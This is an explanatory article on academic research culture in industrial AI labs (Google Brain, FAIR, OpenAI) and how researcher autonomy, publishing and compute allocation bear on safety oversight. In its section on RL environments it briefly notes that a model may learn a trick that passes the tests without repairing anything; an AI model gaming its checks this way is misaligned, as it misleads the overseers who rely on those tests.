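# Academic research culture in industrial AI labs and its effect on safety oversight

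## Researcher autonomy and oversight: what the terms mean

Academic research culture is the set of habits scientists learn at universities of choosing their own problems, publishing what they find, and letting other scientists, not managers, judge the result. These habits spread to artificial intelligence (AI) companies on a large scale in the 2010s, when Google Brain, Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and OpenAI offered academics much of the freedom they had at universities. The companies behind these labs now sell AI products, and some of the systems they build could do serious harm. This raises the questions of how much of that freedom is left and whether it helps or hinders the people whose job is to check dangerous work.

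How academic research culture affects safety oversight depends on who decides what inside a *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses the term only for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Autonomy* is the share of those decisions that researchers make themselves. *Oversight* means checks on a piece of work by people who do not run it but can change or stop it.

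### The norms of university science

The standard account of the ideals behind university science is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. It describes four norms that scientists learn from example and enforce on one another. *Universalism* means that claims are judged by impersonal tests, regardless of who makes them. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings are owned in common. Discoverers gain recognition but not property, and they gain it only by publishing. *Disinterestedness* keeps private motives such as ambition from distorting results. *Organized skepticism* means withholding judgement until the evidence is in, even about beliefs that churches, governments or businesses would prefer scientists to leave alone.

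Of the four, disinterestedness bears most directly on oversight, and it is easy to misread. Merton did not think scientists were unusually honest people; he saw no satisfactory evidence of that. He explained the rarity of fraud by the fact that fellow experts can check a result, and he wrote of the "rigorous policing" that scientists undergo. So university science, on his account, has plenty of control in it. But the control comes from peers, it mostly comes once there is a result to look at, and it concerns whether the result is true. Merton's scheme has no place for someone who asks beforehand whether an experiment might hurt people. (In a footnote that he added after the war, he remarked that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work.)

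Peer control also depends on two conditions. Merton argued that it weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. It also requires that colleagues can see the work, which Merton thought plainly conflicted with commerce. He cited an American court ruling that allows an inventor to withhold a discovery from the public altogether. Having lay customers and trade secrets makes both conditions harder for a company to meet, no matter how academic its staff are.

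These norms describe what people think they ought to do, and universities predictably fall short of them in practice.

### The professor who runs a laboratory

Merton's norms leave out how a university laboratory works from day to day, including who is in charge. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on American academic chemistry written after a series of laboratory accidents, compares the professor who heads a laboratory to a small business owner and university leaders to a mayor or city manager. The professor raises much of the money from sponsors outside the university, sets the direction of the research, and answers to no boss directly about safety. University leaders rely on inspections, fines and, rarely, closures rather than ordering the business owners to adopt fixed practices. The campus safety office surveys laboratories and gives advice.

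Two features of this arrangement matter for AI labs. First, the National Research Council found that it is often much harder to say who is responsible for safety at a university than in industry. Second, the freedom belongs to the professor, not to everyone in the laboratory. Students and junior researchers depend on the professor's grants for their pay and training, and the Council warned that worry about their careers may make them reluctant to raise safety concerns. "Academic freedom" can therefore describe a laboratory where the professor is very free but junior members don't speak up. When a company adopts academic habits, the effect depends partly on whether it gives the professor's position to every researcher or only to a few team leaders.

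### Strategic and operational autonomy

University scientists who move to a company usually expect to lose some freedom. The management scholar Lotte Bailyn thought that most discussions of this loss confused two kinds of freedom. *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (Bailyn, 1984) distinguishes them, drawing on four years of research in the central laboratories of large American and British corporations, where most of the staff were physicists and electronics engineers. *Strategic autonomy* is the freedom to set one's own research agenda. *Operational autonomy* is the freedom to decide how to attack a problem once somebody has set it, within the resources that the organisation provides.

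Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose which questions to research, and operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to research them. A researcher has only operational autonomy if her manager tells her to reduce the rate at which a chatbot invents facts but lets her choose the data, the method and the experiments. A colleague who may pursue any question he likes, but needs approval for each assistant, each block of computing time and each change of plan, has only strategic autonomy.

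Bailyn kept meeting people in the colleague's position. Laboratories competed for graduates of the best universities, so recruiters promised more open-ended research than the job would contain. Managers then gave newcomers little direction because they believed scientists work best when left alone. But the managers still had to deliver results the corporation could use, and since they had set no clear assignments, they controlled the details instead. Staff complained that they had no say over technicians, hiring or even the light bulbs. One found that even flawless work could count as a failure if he had been working on the wrong thing.

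Most of the people Bailyn interviewed did not want strategic autonomy. In one laboratory only two of 16 cared about autonomy in the academic sense, and in another only three of 14 did. She proposed that researchers should start their careers with low strategic and high operational autonomy, and gain strategic autonomy with experience. Her evidence for this is thin, as she said herself, and comes from the recollections of ten people at one company. On a scale that ran up to 9, five top performers remembered starting with an average strategic autonomy of 3.1, compared with 5.6 for five more ordinary colleagues, while the two groups' operational scores had been nearly the same.

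The distinction does not depend on what researchers want, but the finding about their preferences may not fully carry over to AI. Bailyn suspected that her subjects had either chosen industry because they cared little for academic freedom or adapted to what industry rewards. The first generation of AI lab researchers joined in response to an explicit offer of that freedom, so more of them probably wanted it.

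### Bell Labs as the older model

The best-known company laboratory with academic habits is Bell Telephone Laboratories, which the American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm set up in 1925. Its physicists built the first transistor in 1947. A year later one of its mathematicians, Claude Shannon, published the founding paper of information theory in the company's own technical journal. AT&T could afford long-range research because its regulated near-monopoly on telephone service in the United States meant the research did not have to pay for itself quickly. No frontier AI lab is in that position today. Bell Labs scientists had wide latitude in what they studied but less in when they could disclose it. The company kept the transistor secret for about six months while its lawyers prepared the patents.

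### Oversight is not the same as management

Companies restrict researchers for many reasons, few of which have to do with danger. *Going Underground*, a study of "bootlegging" (research that employees pursue without their managers' knowledge), describes the usual dilemma of corporate research. Autonomy without accountability may leave the research disconnected from the company, while strict accountability may tie it to the company's past ways of working. Accountability here means accountability to the company's strategy. A lab that has product managers choose projects instead of its scientists reduces the scientists' autonomy without adding any check on safety. A lab could also let its scientists study whatever they please and still require every risky experiment to pass a review.

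A *safety process* is a fixed procedure, such as a test, a review or a sign-off, that work must pass because it could cause harm. If a team is free to ignore a test's result, the test provides information but is not a safety process. A safety process differs from oversight, though the two often go together. A team that must test its own model and marks the test itself has a process without oversight, while an outside reviewer who can halt a project on her own judgement provides oversight even if there is no fixed process.

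Bailyn's distinction helps to predict where such procedures will meet resistance. Most of them don't affect the choice of problem, but they limit operational autonomy by determining which tests come first, who has to sign, and what must wait. Her subjects cared most about this kind of autonomy and spoke bitterly about losing it. "These approval processes destroy initiative," one of them told her. Those approvals existed to keep research useful to the business, so the complaint is not evidence that safety approvals are misplaced. It does suggest that researchers may see a safety sign-off as more of the bureaucracy they already resent, and that a lab that had required few other approvals would have an easier time introducing one.

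### Training runs, RL environments and releases

Some decisions in an AI lab concern things that have no close counterpart in a chemistry department. An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called *parameters*. A *training run* is one continuous process in which computers adjust the parameters using data or tasks. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers call both the chips and the computing power they supply *compute*.

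Part of the training is usually *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *RL environment* is a set of such tasks with their automatic scoring. For example, an environment might consist of faulty programs and tests, with a reward whenever the model's repair passes the tests. The person who writes the scoring rule strongly influences what the model learns, and may accidentally reward a trick that passes the tests without repairing anything. The model also runs code and operates software tools during RL, so a training run can go wrong well before any customer has seen the model.

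A *release* gives people outside the company access to a model. The company can later withdraw a model it offers through a chat product or an interface for programmers, but it cannot take back parameters it has published for anyone to download.

A company's staff may be the only people using a model for a long time between the end of its training and its release. Field and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4. Some models may never be released, and a safety process that begins at release would not cover them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The 25 interviewees were well placed, but they had volunteered from among 182 people invited,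 so their views in late summer 2025 are a weak basis for prediction.

### Five decisions

Autonomy is too general to observe directly in a company, so it is easier to look at decisions. Five decisions cover most of the autonomy that academics took for granted and most of what could go wrong.

| Decision | If the researchers decide | If others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the project | A scientist picks the problem | Managers assign it, or allot the compute that it needs |
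| Publishing | The authors submit a paper when they think it is ready | Company reviewers read it first and can delay or block it |
| Releasing a model | The team that built the model puts it out | A separate group examines the model and can hold it back |
| Starting or stopping a training run | The team launches, alters and halts its own runs | Someone outside the team must agree, or can order a halt |
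| Speaking to outsiders | Staff talk to academics, evaluators, officials and reporters as they see fit | The company settles who may talk, and about what |

The effect of researcher autonomy on safety oversight varies across the rows of the table. If researchers alone decide on a release or a training run, nobody else inside the company can stop them, so more autonomy means less oversight. More freedom to publish and speak to outsiders often increases oversight, because a paper lets outsiders check the company's claims, and an employee who can talk to an outside evaluator may bring in a check that management would not have chosen. However, a paper can also spread a dangerous method. Freedom to choose projects could have either effect, since a researcher may study the company's own safety problems or ignore them.

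A lab can give researchers freedom over one of these decisions and strictly control another because the decisions affect the company differently and usually need approval from different people. Publishing gives ideas to competitors, so lawyers and executives take an interest. A large training run uses compute that other teams want. A release brings revenue but also exposes the company to blame if the model misbehaves. A scientist's choice of problem may cost the company little more than a salary unless the work needs thousands of chips.

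Researchers who study industrial science reached a similar view before the AI boom. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, noted that some scholars see university and company research as different in kind while others see them converging. They compared the two on four dimensions, including the nature of the research and how much independence the organisation allows. The follow-up paper, *Conflicting Logics?*, uses survey data on more than 5,000 researchers and treats the disclosure of results as a separate dimension from the character of the workplace. It also treats the dimensions as interdependent, and they should be treated the same way in AI labs. Freedom to choose a project means little to a researcher who cannot get compute, and outsiders will struggle to check a published result about a model that only the company can use.

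Whether academic culture persists in the labs therefore has five answers, some of which are matters of degree. In an undated statement of its research philosophy, Google offers staff the freedom to work on important problems with no tie to immediate product needs. It also describes there how it manages research as a portfolio, with milestones for every project, so the strategic autonomy it offers is subject to a budget.

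Autonomy can also differ between people in the same laboratory. Bailyn found a few employees in every laboratory she studied who had a high degree of both kinds of autonomy, most of them with long service. She took the senior post of IBM Fellow as the model for that position.

Universities do not always give researchers more freedom than companies do. Several of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that their leaders encouraged discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, a scenario that many of the interviewees considered dangerous. One thought that an academic, by contrast, could lose funding for raising the subject.

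## What Google Brain, FAIR and early OpenAI offered academics, and why

Google Brain, FAIR and OpenAI all recruited from the same small pool of specialists in *deep learning*, the technique of training large networks of simple computing units on data. Many of these specialists had university posts or could expect to get one. A technology company could easily beat a university on salary and computing power, but recruits commonly worried about losing their freedom, and the labs set out to reassure them. Google and Facebook told researchers that they could choose their own problems, while OpenAI's founding promise was mostly about publishing.

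### Google Brain

Google Brain began in 2011 as a deep-learning project inside Google. The team's leader, the computer scientist Jeff Dean, wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (2017) that the biggest problems in machine learning needed the broadest exploration of new ideas, "which is why our researchers set their own agendas". Google told recruits that Brain researchers could also decide how involved to be with existing products, and could choose between basic and applied work as their results required.

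In Bailyn's terms, this is strategic autonomy, and researchers had nearly as much of it as a professor has. This was unusual even at Google, where some other teams took what the company called a "hybrid" approach, balancing curiosity and application to varying degrees. Brain kept a portfolio of projects, as Google's research generally does, but Google did not explain to recruits who would step in if the projects individuals picked did not form a sensible mix.

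Brain published a great deal. In 2017 the field's main annual conference, NeurIPS (then called NIPS), accepted 23 of the team's papers. That was 42 percent of Brain's submissions, compared with a conference average of 20 percent. A third of Brain's papers that year had at least one author from another institution.

Careers at Brain also depended partly on outside scientists. A researcher whom Google laid off from the team in January 2023 recalled in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) that the company had for some time linked researchers' promotions to external recognition of their work. Universities also rely on peers to judge researchers, but this practice weakens oversight because a committee that looks for recognition among scientists has little reason to promote someone for a careful safety test that nobody outside the company will read about.

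Brain also trained beginners, much as a university department does. Its residency programme gave people who wanted to learn machine learning research a year alongside the team's members. The first 27 residents started in 2016 and wrote more than 40 papers that leading conferences accepted. A second group of 36 followed in 2017. The team also hosted more than 50 interns a year, and about a quarter of its publications that year had an intern as a co-author. The team's researchers had the freedom to set an agenda, while the residents worked under their mentorship. A resident with twelve months to impress a mentor is in a similar position to the chemistry students who the National Research Council thought might hesitate to raise a safety concern.

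### FAIR and the joint university posts

Facebook, now Meta, started FAIR in late 2013. In a post for the lab's tenth anniversary, Meta (2023) recalled that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had gone to the NeurIPS conference to persuade researchers to join. He built the lab with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who kept his professorship at New York University. Meta still ranked "the freedom to conduct exploratory research" as the most important of FAIR's advantages. An anniversary post is likely to be flattering, and Meta was equally proud in it of the products that had used FAIR's research.

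About four years after the launch, Facebook said that FAIR's researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda" and published openly. Facebook defended letting many of them split their time between the company and a university, which went further than anything Google advertised for Brain. Joelle Pineau also worked at McGill, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech, Pascal Vincent at the Université de Montréal, and others at universities in London, New York and Tel Aviv.

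Facebook argued that these joint posts let researchers stay in academia. They went on teaching, advising graduate students and publishing, and Facebook compared them to professors of medicine, law and business who also practise. Facebook also said it was giving millions to the universities it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising funds and more time with their students. In Paris, it had raised the number of doctoral students it supported under a French scheme from 15 to 40.

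Three American computer science professors, Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, disagreed in a 2018 essay called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, which argued that dual affiliation harms academia.

Facebook's description shows how a professor's loyalties to the university and the company could conflict. Some of the doctoral students it planned to support would work "on topics of interest to FAIR" under the direction of their professors. If the professor also works for FAIR, the student has no adviser who is clearly independent of the company. The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks. A surgeon who also teaches is treating patients, whereas a FAIR researcher does much the same research in both jobs, and the company has an interest in which questions the researcher takes up at the university. Facebook listed the posts and the funding but gave no evidence of how the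 students fared.

The posts could weaken or strengthen oversight. Merton's peer control relies on colleagues who have no private stake in a result, and a field has fewer of them when its leading professors are on company payrolls. But a researcher with a secure university job is freer to object or leave than an employee with a mortgage and no other job. Which effect was larger at FAIR is unknown.

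### OpenAI

OpenAI grew out of a dinner in Menlo Park, California, in the summer of 2015. Greg Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe and would become OpenAI's chief technology officer, describes the conversation in *My path to OpenAI*. The guests, who included the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, agreed that an organisation meant to make AI beneficial had to be a non-profit, so that no other incentive would dilute its mission. They also thought it had to work at the front of the field, which meant hiring the best researchers. They wondered whether anyone could still assemble such a group from scratch, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible".

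In its founding announcement in December, OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also promised to share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It did not promise that researchers would set their own agendas. Its backers had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

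These lines were written to attract recruits. Three days before the launch, Musk emailed Altman about how much the opening summary mattered, because "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message among correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's reply to it. The promises could still have been sincere, but Musk's motive explains why they are about what a researcher would like to hear.

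OpenAI's recruits turned down more money. When established technology companies learned of the project, they made the new hires enormous offers, some of them at the NeurIPS conference, and the founders had to delay the announcement. Wojciech Zaremba, who had interned at both Google and Facebook, called the sums "borderline crazy" but joined OpenAI anyway.

Academic freedom was one of several reasons recruits joined OpenAI. In the week of the launch, Fan (2015) interviewed Andrej Karpathy, who was finishing his doctorate at Stanford, for *Inside OpenAI*. Karpathy said that he had got into trouble for sharing too much from inside companies, and that he "really, really" enjoyed being free to publish, tweet and blog. But he had joined mainly because of who else was on the team. He also thought that OpenAI's non-profit status gave it the moral high ground.

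Karpathy said that researchers at OpenAI proposed papers and ideas themselves, while the group was trying to work out how these could combine into a larger whole. He thought OpenAI was closest in vision and philosophy to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014.

DeepMind is the usual contrast to Brain. The former Brain researcher called DeepMind's culture "top-down" and Brain's "bottom-up", and predicted that the two would clash when Google merged them in April 2023. This description comes from one person on the other team, and "top-down" could mean several things. A lab whose leaders choose a few large goals may still give its staff plenty of operational autonomy. But DeepMind suggests that a company could attract first-rate researchers without promising each of them their own research agenda. A directed lab also has someone with the authority to stop a project, though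 that person may never use it for safety.

### Why companies paid in freedom

Google's generosity puzzled even people who benefited from it. The former Brain researcher had worked on a team that applied machine learning to smell, and wondered why an advertising company would pay for that. Researchers usually had to choose between freedom at a university and money in industry. Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR were offering both, paying hundreds of people roughly ten times an academic salary to do pure research.

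*Why did Google Brain exist?* gives hiring as one reason Google funded open-ended research. A company that needs several thousand machine learning engineers can make itself attractive to them by employing a handful of famous researchers. The smell project was probably meant to bring this kind of prestige. Another reason is that open-ended research sometimes produced very valuable results. Brain's pure research led to TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks; a large improvement in Google Translate; and the *transformer*, the network design on which today's chatbots are based.

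Google gave its results away partly because it could not keep them anyway, since researchers who resign take their knowledge with them. It also had a reason that the former researcher called the "catalyst theory". Publishing important work in a field such as language processing drew other people into it, and their progress was useful to a company that could bring new methods to a billion users. Google would benefit as long as its share of the extra progress was worth more than the research had cost.

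That calculation holds only if no rival can use the results equally well. Once OpenAI allied with Microsoft, Google faced a competitor with as many customers and computers, and the former researcher judged the catalyst theory "almost certainly dead".

This is an insider's reconstruction, by someone who had just lost their job, not a record of what Google's executives decided. Still, the motives it gives are all business reasons, not a belief that scientists ought to be free. Each of those reasons could weaken, and Google could then withdraw the freedom without changing its views.

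### What scientists give up in order to publish

Freedom would be a cheap form of pay if scientists accepted lower salaries in return for it. It is hard to show that they do, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and higher salaries. A simple comparison of salaries may therefore show that the freest scientists are also among the best paid.

The economist Scott Stern addressed this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a permanent job. Many had several offers. By comparing the offers each person received, Stern held ability constant, at least as far as employers could see it.

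In *Scientific workforce*, the economist Heidi Williams (2015) takes her students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology through Stern's results, giving the core sample as 164 job offers to 66 people. Stern recorded whether each employer permitted publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue existing research. When he compared across people, the link between these features and pay was small, positive and statistically insignificant. When he compared each person's own offers, it turned negative. The science-friendly jobs paid about 20 percent less, so a biologist with a $100,000 offer from a closed laboratory would typically have had one of around $80,000 from an open one. The pattern was similar when he excluded university jobs, so low university pay alone does not explain it.

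Sixty-six biologists are a small sample for drawing conclusions about computer scientists a decade later. The result also doesn't explain why people accepted lower pay. Williams points out that a young scientist might do so because publications advertise her ability to future employers, even if she cares little about openness itself.

Researchers' reasons for valuing the freedom to publish matter once a company wants to withdraw it. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found that the pay rise they would want in return for not publishing varied widely, with some willing to stop for nothing. Those who valued publications mainly for their job prospects wanted a smaller rise than those who published to advance knowledge, and more able scientists wanted a larger one. If AI researchers are similar, a lab that stops publishing can keep its careerists with a fairly small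 pay rise, while the people who most believe in open science will want more or leave. Those people may well also be the most inclined to tell outsiders about a problem, though the survey did not cover that.

Brain's high salaries do not contradict Stern, who compared the offers that different employers made to the same person. An AI researcher earned far more at Google than at a university, but that difference does not show what she could have earned in Google's advertising division. Zaremba's rejected offers allow the right kind of comparison, but one case is not enough for an estimate.

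### When direction beats freedom

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built on Stern's finding in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* to model when a scientist should be free and when a manager should direct her. In their model, a product requires a chain of research stages and is worth *V* if every stage succeeds and nothing otherwise.

At each stage a scientist can follow a "practical" line, which has a probability *p* of completing the stage, or an "alternative" line, which may be more fun but has no chance of moving the project on. She prefers the practical line with probability *α*, and nobody knows which she will prefer until she has looked closely at the problem.

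A scientist who is free to choose her line of research works for a basic wage *R*. If she were certain that a manager would overrule her choice, she would demand extra pay of *z*. But there is a chance *α* that she will want to follow the manager's practical line anyway, so a company that directs her has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

At the last stage the company's expected profits are:

- with direction, *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
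- with freedom, *αpV* − *R*

Directing the scientist is more profitable when (1 − *α*)*pV* is greater than (1 − *α*)*z*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *α*) gives *pV* > *z*. Her tastes don't affect the choice because direction makes a difference, and bothers her, only when she would otherwise have worked on something else.

Suppose the chance of success is one in ten and *z* is $200,000. Under the rule, the switch comes at *V* = $2 million. To compare profits on either side of it, suppose also that the basic wage is $100,000 and that she would choose the practical line four times out of five. The premium for directing her is then a fifth of *z*, or $40,000.

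| Value of the finished product | Expected profit if she is free | Expected profit if a manager directs her |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 million | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $20 million | $1,500,000 | $1,860,000 |

Paying her a higher wage to be obedient is worthwhile only when the prize is large. The company then loses far more from the one time in five that she pursues something else than it would spend on the higher wage.

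The same rule applies to earlier stages, with the value of reaching the next stage in place of *V*. In the $20 million case, reaching the last stage is worth $1.86 million to the company. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth $186,000, just under *z*. So at the stage before last, the company does slightly better by leaving her alone, with an expected profit of $48,800 against $46,000, and it should start directing her at the last stage. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the odds of success vary from stage to stage, the company never does best by directing early research and leaving later research free.

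Their paper is mainly about universities, where they assume scientists have complete freedom, and companies, where they assume managers direct all the work. But they also consider companies in between, and mention Google, which apparently gave certain employees a day a week for their own research. In their model of these companies, a manager can overrule a scientist only after making the effort to understand her work, and otherwise she is free by default. How much effort the manager makes depends on what is at stake. Suppose the effort needed to understand the work for certain is worth $250,000, and the other numbers from the example stay the same. At the last stage, the chance that the manager steps in is 8 percent for the $2 million product and 80 percent for the $20 million one.

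This version fits what the former Brain researcher remembered. Early on, nobody knew what deep learning could do, so Google let the researchers decide where it should go. As the technology became familiar, managers began to feel they could judge for themselves, and researchers lost some of their freedom. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, then gave researchers back some power, because once again only they could say what the models were capable of. Even so, they could feel the managers "breathing on their necks". Chatbots were both very new, which in the theoretical model protects researchers' freedom, and very valuable commercially, which threatens it.

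The model therefore predicts less freedom as products become more valuable. A higher *V* also moves the switch to an earlier stage, so managers start to direct research they would once have considered too far from the market. Pay should also rise to compensate scientists for the control they lose.

Aghion and colleagues treat academic freedom as a commitment that a university can make and a firm cannot. A firm can promise not to overrule its scientists, but its owner keeps the right to do so and will use it when enough money is at stake. Tenure is the familiar form of the university's commitment, and the labs had nothing like it to offer. FAIR's part-time professors did have university jobs to go back to, which did not bind the company but gave it a stronger reason to keep its word.

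The AI labs fit the model less neatly on wages, which are central to it, because a pay gap of 20 percent looks small beside the sums at stake in AI. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's method misses people who would refuse a company job at any salary, since they never collect company offers to compare. A company can hire such people only by offering them freedom. This probably explains the labs' behavior better, as they were competing for particular people whom money alone might not have attracted.

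The transformer also fits the model poorly. In an extended version of the model, scientists who stray from their planned work sometimes start valuable new lines of research, but a private company won't fund these because they are too far from any payoff to justify company wages. Google did fund such research and made money from it, though it let much of the value go to others. The former Brain researcher attributed many colleagues' departures partly to a feeling that Google was holding back its discoveries while others turned them into products.

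### What the offers left out

The labs' statements cover some of the five decisions in detail and barely touch the others.

| Decision | Google Brain | FAIR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the project | Researchers set their own agendas | Researchers control their own agenda | No promise |
| Publishing | Regular papers at top conferences | Open publication | "Strongly encouraged" |
| Releasing a model | Tools such as TensorFlow free to all | Open sharing of code and models, as Meta described it in 2023 | Code among the things to publish |
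| Starting or stopping a training run | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| Speaking to outsiders | Regular work with other institutions | Joint university posts | Free collaboration with other institutions |

On their recruiting pages, none of the three labs promised or required a review of whether research might do harm. They may still have had internal rules, since a recruiting page is an unlikely place to set out a safety procedure. The omission is also understandable for Brain and FAIR, because in the mid-2010s their best-known systems labelled photographs and translated sentences, and a failed training run mostly wasted electricity.

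OpenAI has less of an excuse, because its founders talked about danger from the start. Altman had told Brockman that the lab's purpose was "to build safe human-level AI". In its founding announcement, OpenAI warned that such a system could do damage on a scale hard to imagine if built or used incorrectly. Yet Karpathy told Fan that the group was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of its planned research looked conventional. When asked whether AI research needed restraints to keep it safe, Karpathy said no, at least not from the top down and not yet.

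He proposed openness instead. He thought it safer to have many experts who knew about one another's work than to let one company monopolize the results. This is a serious argument for treating the academic habit of publishing as a safety measure in itself. Openness works best against the risk that most worried OpenAI's founders, a single profit-seeking company pulling far ahead. It works much less well for a discovery that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because other scientists can scrutinize it only once they have it. When Fan raised that possibility, Karpathy compared it to the gene-editing method CRISPR, about which scientists had just held a conference in Washington. He said "we'd have to talk about it" if something similar came up at OpenAI.

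Freedom did produce some work that helps with oversight. Dean mentions that two Brain researchers, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, launched *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning, and that others on the team built a visual tool that shows how neural networks behave on simple problems. A product manager might not have asked for either. Anyone examining a model needs to understand what is going on inside it. These researchers helped meet that need out of curiosity, without any safety rule, but a lab that relies on curiosity gets only the safety research that its staff happen to find interesting.

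Managers who take over the choice of projects will not necessarily do better. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the company considers the value of the product, the odds of success and the scientist's wage, but not harm to other people. It applies the same rule to a harmless $20 million product as to one that might do $100 million of damage to strangers, unless it expects to pay for the damage.

On an early mission page, from when it had a full-time staff of 60, OpenAI said it would not keep information private for private benefit. In the long term, however, it expected to create "formal processes" for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. These processes would apply to what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI did not say who would run them, and it did not mention similar processes for what it trained.

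## Who chooses the projects now that compute is scarce

Google Brain offered to let researchers set their own agendas, which cost the company little when an experiment needed only a few chips. The most ambitious experiments now need thousands, and a researcher who may choose any project still has to get the compute for it. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), reprinted in full by Advisor Perspectives, describes how this changed life for Google's AI staff. Former employees recalled that until fairly recently, models were small enough that a meaningful project needed only modest computing power.

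### Brain's market in chips

Brain divided its chips through an internal market. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, told Bloomberg that each researcher at Brain received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. David Luan, who helped lead Brain for about a year before founding the startup Adept in 2022, called it the "Brain Credit Marketplace" in the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*.

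Suppose, in a simplified version of such a market, that 20 researchers share 1,000 chips and each gets 100 credits a day. If they all spend everything, a chip costs two credits for the day and each researcher gets 50 chips. On a quiet day when only ten researchers are working, the price falls to one credit and each of them gets 100 chips. On a busy day, all 1,000 chips cost 2,000 credits, which is the whole group's allowance, so a researcher who wants them all has to persuade the other 19 to run nothing.

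Some researchers pooled their credits. Goldie said they also used the credits of teammates who were on vacation or asleep, and she remembered this as "a powerful way that you could bond together".

The market gave everyone at Brain a little freedom to choose their own projects, whatever their manager thought, but it made very large projects almost impossible. Luan said that anyone with a giant job "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". He thought a research leader should move resources to the ideas that were working and close down the others, and that Google did not usually do this when he was there.

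Luan blamed the market for Google's failure to build GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI finished in 2020. Google had invented the transformer, and its researcher Noam Shazeer was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. Luan would have given Shazeer half of Google's chips. Luan had run engineering at OpenAI, so he has some reason to credit its way of working, but Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, also came to think Google was spreading its compute too thinly. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a later episode of the same podcast, Latent Space, Dean described pushing to unify Google's AI teams and said he had written "a one page memo saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

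OpenAI had begun to concentrate its resources much earlier, well before ChatGPT. When Luan joined, as roughly its thirtieth employee, he worried that it looked like a smaller Google Brain. He helped move it from bottom-up research towards a few large bets, whether or not the work was novel enough to impress other scientists. Aghion and colleagues predicted that companies would direct their scientists more as products became more valuable, but at OpenAI the size of the experiments seems to have been enough reason to do so.

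### Google after the merger

In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" (Fortune, 2023). Dean moved out of management.

Individual researchers still have a pool of compute, Dai told Bloomberg, but it shrinks whenever Google is training a large model. Researchers who want more compute often pick a short-term question whose answer might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders find such requests easier to justify. Google can also withdraw compute it has promised. In 2024 a large training run led it to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

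Dai himself left because he thought Google would never give him enough compute for a project, though it had not forbidden the work. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but soon concluded that he would not get the compute at Google.

Google can steer researchers towards Gemini without ordering them to work on it. Tom McGrath, who left the company in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers at the top labs work on language models even though their real interests are elsewhere. He said the carrot is compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big training run, and the stick is that "you won't have any accelerators [AI chips] if you don't". A laid-off Brain researcher had predicted in *Why did Google Brain exist?* that Google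 would push its staff towards language models, "first with the carrot, and then the stick".

Seniority does not guarantee compute either. Shazeer left Google to start a company, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. He would have seemed likely to have the freedom that Bailyn found among a few long-serving staff.

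Google's researchers also compete with its customers for compute. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* describes researchers' frustration that Google's cloud business sells outsiders chips that the researchers themselves cannot get. But in an October 2026 podcast interview, Pichai said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on compute even when this limits cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Both accounts can be true if "frontier research" mostly means Gemini, because a researcher with an unrelated idea could then rank behind both Gemini and paying customers.

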